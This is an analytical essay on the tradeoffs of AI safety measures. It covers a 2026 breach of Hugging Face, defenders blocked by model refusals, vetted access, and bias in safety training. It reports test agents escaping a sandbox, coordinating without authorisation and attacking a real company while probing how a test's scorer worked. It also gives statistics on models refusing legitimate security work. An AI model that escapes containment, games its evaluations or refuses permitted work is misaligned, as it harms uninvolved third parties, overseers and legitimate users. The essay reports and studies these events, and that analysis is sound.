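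Competition and the fear of lawsuits would therefore probably have produced most of the secrecy about data, labour and energy anyway. Safety rules have probably made companies more open about risks, because the market gives them little reason to disclose their products' dangers. The restrictions on independent testers are a clearer case of a safety measure reducing scrutiny, but companies could largely fix this by adopting Longpre's proposal.

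Critics can still argue that safety makes commercial secrecy easier to defend. A company that says it is withholding details to protect the public may face fewer questions than one that says it is protecting its profits. Nobody has measured that effect, but researchers could start with SB 53, which requires companies to justify their redactions. They could count how often companies cite public safety and how often they cite trade secrets, and assess whether the redacted details would have helped an attacker.

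## A capability test and blocked defenders in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

AI developers run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as break into computer systems. In July 2026 one of these tests at OpenAI led to the break-in at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them. Critics complain that safety tests can cause the harm they are supposed to measure, and that safeguards against hacking also block the people who defend against it.

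### How a test reached a real company

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) a piece of software and asks it to break in through a particular flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using them for hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

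According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal system during training in May, and some reached the internet. OpenAI had allowed neither. An OpenAI team noticed in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked the internal system offline. Security staff rebuilt it without realising what the messages meant, and the tests then resumed.

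Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account of the next few days in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

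Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw involved did not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and got into Hugging Face's internal systems using login details they had found online and previously unknown software flaws.

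Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and shut the agents out. It announced the breach on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. Its own alarm went off on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

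The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline according to which Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests. They also read some search records but did not alter any public models. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace stolen credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI also found that its agents had used accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

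Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded in July that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found an illegitimate way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

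Their investigation was partly independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The three spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. These were far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates. The investigation did not cover what happened during training or how OpenAI's staff responded, so for those we rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

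### Should developers stop running such tests?

The test did cause this breach. OpenAI set the agents hacking tasks with the filters removed, then lost control of the agents, and some of the harm fell on a company that had never agreed to take part. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to a conviction. But no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. Weak accountability, one of the existing problems critics complain about, could therefore extend to the tests.

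The usual defence is that the fault lay in how OpenAI ran the test, and a good deal of evidence supports this. A developer has to switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do without them, but can still monitor the model. OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on this test. The company now estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In a new test built after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

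OpenAI's engineers worked out both figures after they knew what to look for, so the figures may make the safeguards look more effective than they were. The missed warnings are harder to dismiss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

Better containment may not be enough for long, though. OpenAI had checked the sandbox before using it, and the agents still got out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This is a reason for laboratories to be more cautious in everything they do with agents, including tests. The messages and the unauthorised internet access began in ordinary training, so a ban on capability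 tests would have left much of the danger in place.

Defenders of testing also argue that if laboratories didn't look for dangerous abilities, the public would learn of them when a criminal used them. OpenAI says it uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. This is a good argument for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release to the public. I find it weaker for the research model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it and criminals could have used it only by stealing it. The test may still have given useful warning about other companies' models, since OpenAI expects many of them, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

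Testers can get the same warning with less risk to real companies if every target is fake. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models in simulations of long cyberattacks, and OpenAI cites the institute's results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can sustain complex operations. But a simulation protects real companies only while the agents stay inside it, so these tests still depend on containment.

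Like OpenAI, Anthropic has lost control of tests. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Neither company has said how many such tests ended without incident, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they go wrong. The rate matters because four known victims would be an argument for stopping the tests if there had been 50 of them, but only for better precautions if there had been 50,000.

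Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any test or training run in which the model can use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In October two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, published guidance on securing test environments and recommended independent testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The guidance is voluntary. Making it compulsory would do more to protect companies like Hugging Face than ending the tests, because laboratories would keep training the same agents even without the tests.

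### Why the commercial models refused

After the attack, Hugging Face staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to learn which credentials the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys. They gave the job to AI agents, starting with frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' filters blocked. Hugging Face did not name the providers, though Fortune (2026) appears to identify the models as Anthropic's.

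The staff then switched to Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue concluded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need more powerful models without restrictions. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since his company's business is built on open models. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

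The refusals hindered Hugging Face during an actual emergency, which makes this better evidence than a hypothetical. But the company has not said how much time it lost, and it doesn't claim that the agents did more damage because of the delay. It also had the hardware and expertise to replace the models that refused, while a company with neither might not have been able to.

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted by CNA, warns that a safety regime puts defenders at a disadvantage if it restricts them while attackers can still get capable models. In this breach, OpenAI had turned off the agents' filters for a test, though Hugging Face suspected at the time that the attack used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model. The breach is therefore poor evidence that criminals already have better tools than defenders, but the open models discussed earlier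 make Olejnik's warning more plausible than it was a year ago.

A better filter could not fully solve the problem, because defenders and attackers often need to write the same thing. Suppose a hospital analyst finds a malicious program on a server, pastes it into a chatbot and asks what it does. A criminal who bought the same program and wants to learn how to use it could send the same message. A filter that checks only the text must allow both requests or block both. The analyst can add that she works for the hospital, but the criminal can claim that too, and CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches fooled models by posing as defenders. To tell the two apart, the company needs information from outside the conversation, such as a verified employer or the account's history.

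The security company Irregular has suggested giving up on intent. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three frontier models refused one request and carried out another for identical actions, because the introductions differed. They would instead judge a request by five things:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
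- how bad that attack could be
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much it would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it

Checking a company's own code for flaws would contribute little to an attack. Writing a program to exploit those flaws would contribute much more, and finding victims and running the program against them would be nearly the whole attack.

Under this scheme a model could probably have helped Hugging Face, since explaining an attack that has already happened is useful to defenders and does little to help anyone start a new one. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that criminals can evade the scheme by spreading an attack over many requests that each look harmless, so companies would still need to watch accounts over time. The ratings also depend on experts' judgement, and each company would have to decide how much risk to accept.

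### How often models refuse security work

The best measurement of how often models refuse defenders comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, all of which were legitimate, but the rate depended heavily on the task.

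| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Checking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. When students said they were authorised to do the work, the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests, compared with 11.6 per cent when they didn't. People may be more likely to mention permission when a request is delicate, which would explain some of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests without the claim, the models accepted more of them, so the claim seems to have made refusal more likely. This could cause problems for autonomous security agents, whose standing instructions are likely to include such a statement.

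Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the share of flat refusals was lower than these figures. The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024. On the other hand, a student's question about a log is much milder than what Hugging Face submitted. The models in the competition never refused to read logs, but the commercial models Hugging Face tried blocked a log full of real attack code.

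No comparable rate seems to be public for the 2026 models, only individual cases. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told The Atlantic that Fable 5 had refused a plain request to review deliberately insecure code for security problems (reprinted in Willison, 2026). She was describing the White House's report on the Amazon jailbreak, which Anthropic had shown her.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers, because there are far more defenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 990 defenders and ten attackers ask a model to analyse malicious software. If the filter stops nine of the attackers and refuses defenders at the measured rate of 34.3 per cent, it blocks about 340 defenders. That could still be worth it if one of the nine attackers would have shut down a hospital and the defenders lost only ten minutes each. If the nine attackers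 moved to an open model, the filter only wasted the defenders' time.

### What evidence is there that safeguards stop attacks?

There is much less evidence about how blocking requests affects attackers. A company can count the requests it blocks, but some of those come from defenders, and it can't see whether a blocked criminal gave up or went elsewhere.

In most public cases, the safeguards failed at first. Linder and colleagues treat the 2025 campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude as a failure of refusals that caused real harm. Anthropic limited that campaign by monitoring accounts, which let it find the group and cut it off. This suggests that monitoring users over time may protect the public better than refusing single requests, and would hinder fewer defenders. But one case can't establish that, and attackers who gave up after a refusal would not appear among the public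 cases.

A developer could measure the benefit directly by hiring two similar teams of skilled testers to attack the same simulated company, one with the filtered model and one without, and letting both use any open model they liked. If the filtered team succeeded half as often, the filter would be valuable. If both teams did equally well because they switched to GLM-5.2, the case for inconveniencing defenders would be weak.

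### Vetted access, and who gets it

The laboratories' answer is vetted access, which gives a capability only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. The financial analyst Shrenik Kothari told CNA that American developers should move towards this instead of removing their safeguards. With vetted access, the developer knows who is asking, information that a text filter lacks.

Anthropic's version is Project Glasswing. In April it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible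 way to choose the first 200, but it excludes nearly every small organisation. Anthropic says that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will probably need such tools, so Glasswing has reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

Small organisations do benefit indirectly. Anthropic's May 2026 update on the programme, *Project Glasswing*, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and everyone who installs that version is safer. It also reports that the partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month.

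Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 by late May. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. This is a decent argument for admitting users gradually. If 200,000 organisations had started scanning the same projects at once, the maintainers would have received many more reports but probably not have fixed many more flaws, and more people would have known about the unfixed ones.

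Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, distrusts the results. He finds it odd that so few of the flaws have been fixed, objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for withholding details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and security researchers customarily wait 90 days. Outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated serious, and found 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be as serious as claimed. If Schneier is right that other models are as good, defenders without access to Mythos lose little, and Anthropic has less reason to restrict it.

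Getting access could be slow even for important defenders. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after the programme began. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days. A defender who applies after discovering an attack will often get an answer only after it is over, so vetted access helps in emergencies only if organisations can register beforehand.

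OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and encourages defenders to apply. It had admitted Hugging Face by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. That was fast, but OpenAI had caused the breach and so had a strong reason to hurry. OpenAI does not say in its two accounts of the incident how many organisations it has admitted or how long an ordinary applicant waits.

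These questions matter more as the restricted models improve. OpenAI warned in August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The public version released in September refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full functions. A defender without approval could be left with a weaker model than a competitor has. Vetting also lets a few laboratories decide which companies get the best protection, and a start-up might lose customers to a larger rival that can advertise its approval. These effects are only possibilities so far, since nobody has compared the sales or security of companies inside and outside these programmes.

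Blocked defenders have some options. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, and its Claude Security tool lets business customers scan their code with a publicly available model. Customers used the tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. An AI laboratory could also approve security firms that each serve hundreds of small clients, which would protect far more organisations than vetting each client separately.

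The remaining option is to run a model on the defender's own machines, as Hugging Face recommends. A reader of its disclosure asked whether this left people without expensive hardware "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that a few small machines could run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results. Renting chips is affordable, at least for a few days. At the price assumed earlier, 25 chips, enough for a model with 2 trillion parameters, cost $1,200 a day. A dental practice or a town council would have more trouble finding someone to set up the model on a Saturday night during an attack.

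## Safety training and content filters in language models

The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators also make mistakes with ordinary users. Critics argue that these mistakes most affect people who already face discrimination, so safety measures also make models less fair. Defenders reply that models without safety training can be openly racist, and that developers can correct most of the mistakes without removing the protection.

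### How filters and training can treat groups unequally

Developers can intervene at three points. Before training, they can filter the text the model will learn from, for example by deleting web pages that contain slurs or obscene words. The model then has less abuse to imitate. But the filter also deletes harmless pages by people who use those words differently, so the model learns less about how those people write.

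Developers can also train the model on human preferences. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, the language model learns to avoid the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate, on average, on texts in African American English.

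Once the model is in use, developers can screen requests or answers with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each message is to be harmful. The system blocks messages that score above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more abuse but also blocks more harmless messages.

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 2 per cent of one group's harmless messages and 6 per cent of another's. If each group sends a million harmless messages, the classifier blocks 20,000 from the first group and 60,000 from the second, and a developer who checks only the overall rate sees 4 per cent. If the first group instead sends 1.9 million and the second sends 100,000, the overall rate is 2.2 per cent, and the developer sees almost no sign of the second group's higher rate.

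A general improvement helps both groups but may leave the inequality in place. If the developer halves both error rates, the classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 messages for the first group and 30,000 for the second, so the second group gains more but still suffers three times as many mistakes. The second group may also benefit most from the filter. If the filter stopped 50,000 threats against members of that group, many of them might accept 60,000 wrongly blocked messages.

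### Whose writing a word list removed

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used collection of web text, from pages gathered in April 2019. One of their filters deleted any page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the collection with and without this filter and found that it had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

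Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 pages removed by a blocklist and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual topics. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers also read a small sample themselves and judged that 22 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the pages in that small sample were therefore ones the blocklist was meant to catch, but it also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

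The filter affected dialects very differently.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues could not ask the writers who they were, so they estimated each text's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The model may be wrong about web pages, which are longer than tweets.

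After filtering, about 256,000 of the 365 million pages, or 0.07 per cent, were in African American English. If these were the 58 per cent that survived the word list, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, or 0.11 per cent of the larger collection. The list therefore made a severe shortage worse, but most of the shortage already existed. Other cleaning steps may have contributed, since one deleted every page that a language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English.

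Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such word lists. They identified what the filter removed but did not compare models trained on the filtered and unfiltered pages, so their study does not show how much worse the filter made any model.

### What happened to GPT-2 when researchers made it less abusive

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested a version of GPT-2 with and without safety measures. They tried four ways of making its output less toxic. One trained the model further on harmless comments. Two steered it away from toxic language as it generated text. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

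The study measured the side effects by *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely next words. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

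The untreated model was already about three times worse at predicting African American English than White-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues strengthened the other steering method, the gap grew to almost 400 times. This extreme result came from an extreme setting, which damaged the model too badly for anyone to sell it. But with every method they measured this way, the gap widened as the treatment got stronger, so the treatment itself was adding to the unfairness.

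Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each variety of English, and paid workers to compare the continuations with those of the untreated GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually also made the writing worse, especially for African American English, where the treated models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the examples used to train the methods to recognize toxic language. Many of the people who labelled those examples did not know African American English and mistook it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the word "Muslim" often appears in toxic comments, and a program can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Better labels would reduce both errors but cost more to collect.

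### Why human feedback hid one prejudice and left another

GPT-2 and the methods tried on it are now old, and developers have since come to rely on human feedback. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examines this newer approach. It distinguishes overt stereotypes, which appear when someone asks a model about African Americans by name, from covert ones, which appear when the model sees only how a person writes.

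To find the covert stereotypes, the researchers used pairs of texts with the same meaning. One text in a pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various next words. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3 per cent after the dialect version and 0.2 per cent after the standard one, it associates laziness 1.5 times as strongly with the dialect. The two sentences differ only in dialect, so the dialect must cause the difference in probability.

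Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 matched pairs of tweets, with one tweet in African American English and the other in standard English, and repeated the experiment with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety. They tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard English. In imaginary trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures don't predict real verdicts. The findings are more relevant to hiring software, which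 may read applicants' social media posts.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback changed. An earlier version of their paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the strongest associations and their average favourability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

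| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved greatly, but the covert ones hardly changed. Human feedback corrects what raters notice. Most raters mark down an insult to a named racial group, but a rater who sees one job recommendation cannot tell that the model would have suggested a better job if the applicant had written in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues add that the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two varieties of English equally.

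Their paper says that human feedback "exacerbates the gap" between covert and overt stereotypes, which is easy to misread as a claim that it made models more prejudiced. The gap grew because the overt stereotypes improved. The small changes in the covert ones were not statistically significant. (GPT-3.5 also had newer training data, so human feedback may not explain all of the difference between the models.)

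The more plausible harm is false reassurance. An employer might test a hiring model by changing only each applicant's stated race, find no difference, and conclude that the model is fair. If the employer would otherwise have distrusted the model and used a fairer method, training with human feedback has indirectly increased discrimination. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### What models do without safety training

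Removing the safety measures would not remove the prejudice. GPT-2 was trained without human feedback, and Hofmann and colleagues found that it associated African Americans with "dirty" and "suspicious" even when the prompts named the group. When the researchers gave it text in African American English instead, it favoured "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy".

The same five words ranked highest for T5, a model trained on C4, from which the word list had removed so much African American English. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in other ways, but it suggests that the word list neither caused nor removed the covert prejudice. A model could learn that prejudice from plenty of material on the web, including parodies of Black speech.

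Most of the harm from stereotypes comes from the original training text, and safety training reduces the overt part of that harm. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the model's writing was already unequal and that the safety methods added further inequality.

Language models learn to refuse requests mainly through safety training. If a model wrongly refuses one group more than another, the training has usually added that harm, even if the underlying prejudice came from the web. Researchers could measure this added harm by sending the same harmless messages to an open model and to one of the thousands of copies that people have modified to remove refusals. In the same experiment, they would also need to test the modified copy on harmful requests to measure how much protection was lost.

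### When a harmless question looks dangerous

*OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of test questions, uses the common definition of over-refusal as a refusal when a safe and plausible answer is possible. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. As with the security requests, a criminal could ask the same thing.

*XSTest* (2023), a test of whether models refuse harmless questions, traces many of these refusals to individual words. One of its questions asks for Harry Potter's criminal history, which is harmless because he is a fictional character. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "blow up a balloon" or "hammer in a tack", and called the questions "not meaningful". The test also includes questions that a model should refuse, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything.

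Words for groups of people can trigger refusals, just as "blow up" can. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a Llama 3 model that refused to reply to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" in case the reply seemed discriminatory. Its safety training was presumably meant to protect Jewish users from abuse, but here it led the model to refuse a message about being Jewish.

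### Do models refuse some users more than others?

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether a user's stated identity affects refusals. They had GPT-3.5 write short introductions for imaginary users, each with an age, sex, ethnicity, political view or favourite American football team. They then sent GPT-3.5 an introduction followed by a sensitive request more than 225,000 times.

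The user's political views had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused less often when the requested argument matched those views. It refused 76 per cent of requests for a conservative argument from liberal users and 44 per cent from conservative users. For liberal arguments, it refused 68 per cent of requests from conservatives and 40 per cent from liberals.

The model also refused Asian-American users more often than users of other ethnic groups, and refused women more often than men when they asked for forbidden information, such as how to do something illegal. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5 to 10 percentage points more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, depending on the type of request. Li and colleagues found that the model often seemed to infer a user's politics from such details. It treated fans of teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives.

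The results for sex and ethnicity are less certain than those for politics. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, the refusal rates for forbidden information also differed significantly, so the wording of the introductions may explain part of the apparent effect of identity. They kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and answered for others, which makes the differences look larger than they would in ordinary use. Many of the requests were also for things a model arguably should refuse. If a model gives a man instructions for a crime but refuses a woman, it treats them unequally, but the refusal doesn't clearly harm her.

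### Which effects persist in the models of 2025 and 2026

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that covert dialect prejudice persists in models from ten institutional and national contexts. African American English raised the probability of words such as "shady" and "aggressive". The study measured these probabilities rather than decisions, so it doesn't establish that the models would reject more job applicants. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored standard English continuations, even after a passage in African American English. Speakers who ask such a model to finish a message may have to translate the result back into their dialect.

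The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Haq and Saldías asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, for one-sentence completions of 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some instructions opened with a short biography, saying for example that the user was a Black man and a sales executive, while others used dialect instead. Qwen never refused, but with Gemma, stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one.

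However, most of these "refusals" may have had little to do with safety. Of 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, only 38 were outright refusals, and the white biography produced the most of these, 15. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which could mean the model was confused by an unfinished sentence. The Black biography produced the most evasions, 630, so users with that biography would have received worse service whatever the cause.

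Evasions fell to 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and Haq and Saldías also conclude from this that the dialect bypasses the safety filters. But evasions fell further, to 95, when the instruction was in standard English without a biography. Leaving out the biography therefore seems to explain the drop better than the dialect does.

Other studies found strong effects in one model and none in others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to answer a survey about abortion stigma in the role of 627 people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 8.1 per cent of the white people and 75 per cent of those whose race was listed as "Other". No other model refused. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found uneven refusals in the same Llama model and warns against drawing conclusions from it about frontier systems. It adds that developers may miss the problem because tests for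 bias often discard refusals before scoring the answers, so a model that refused every question from one group could still pass.

Frontier models show such differences too. *Hearsay* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini by telling them that a medical scan or a photograph of a patient's skin was attached when nothing was. The right response was to decline to diagnose. Across three models and three kinds of image, the patient's described race, sex or age affected whether the model declined or invented a diagnosis in six of the nine combinations. The link was strongest for Claude and skin images, at 0.92 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Here, the patients at risk are those for whom the model declines too rarely.

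Models can also protect some groups from abuse more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Llama model refused to produce harmful content most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Christians and atheists were also among the least protected. A developer could defend some difference because some groups face far more abuse, but Taoists who are targeted would still get less protection.

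*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that smaller and regionally specialised models often had much larger gaps between groups than frontier models did. It also reports that raw comparisons can exaggerate the gaps, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a test. After correction for this, the largest gap in refusals was 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. Li and colleagues found much larger differences, though they used different tests.

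### Can developers reduce wrongful refusals without weakening protection?

Some developers have clearly reduced over-refusal. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open-weight models in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They told each model to play a person of a particular race, sex, religion or disability, then asked it to do harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. The table shows the share of these rating requests that models from three families wrongly refused.

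| Developer | Older model | Refused | Newer model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | Qwen2.5 32B | 0% |
| Google | Gemma 7B | 0.2% | Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% |

Google's newer models did worse than its older ones. The role also mattered less than the choice of model. Llama 2 13B refused about 75 per cent of these requests without a role, and adding one raised the figure by 12 percentage points. Across all models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7 per cent for a Black role, 12.3 per cent for a white one and 4.3 per cent for a man whose race the instruction did not mention. Most of the effect therefore came from mentioning race at all. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of such roles.

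When a model stops refusing altogether, the unequal refusals disappear too. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not measure how often the newer models produce harmful answers, and a model with no safety training would also have scored close to zero. The improvement supports the defenders' reply only if the newer models still protect against harmful answers.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It trained them on artificial examples of forbidden requests and of similar but harmless ones. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its automated test from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless requests, and Anthropic reduced these refusals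 by training the classifiers better rather than abandoning them.

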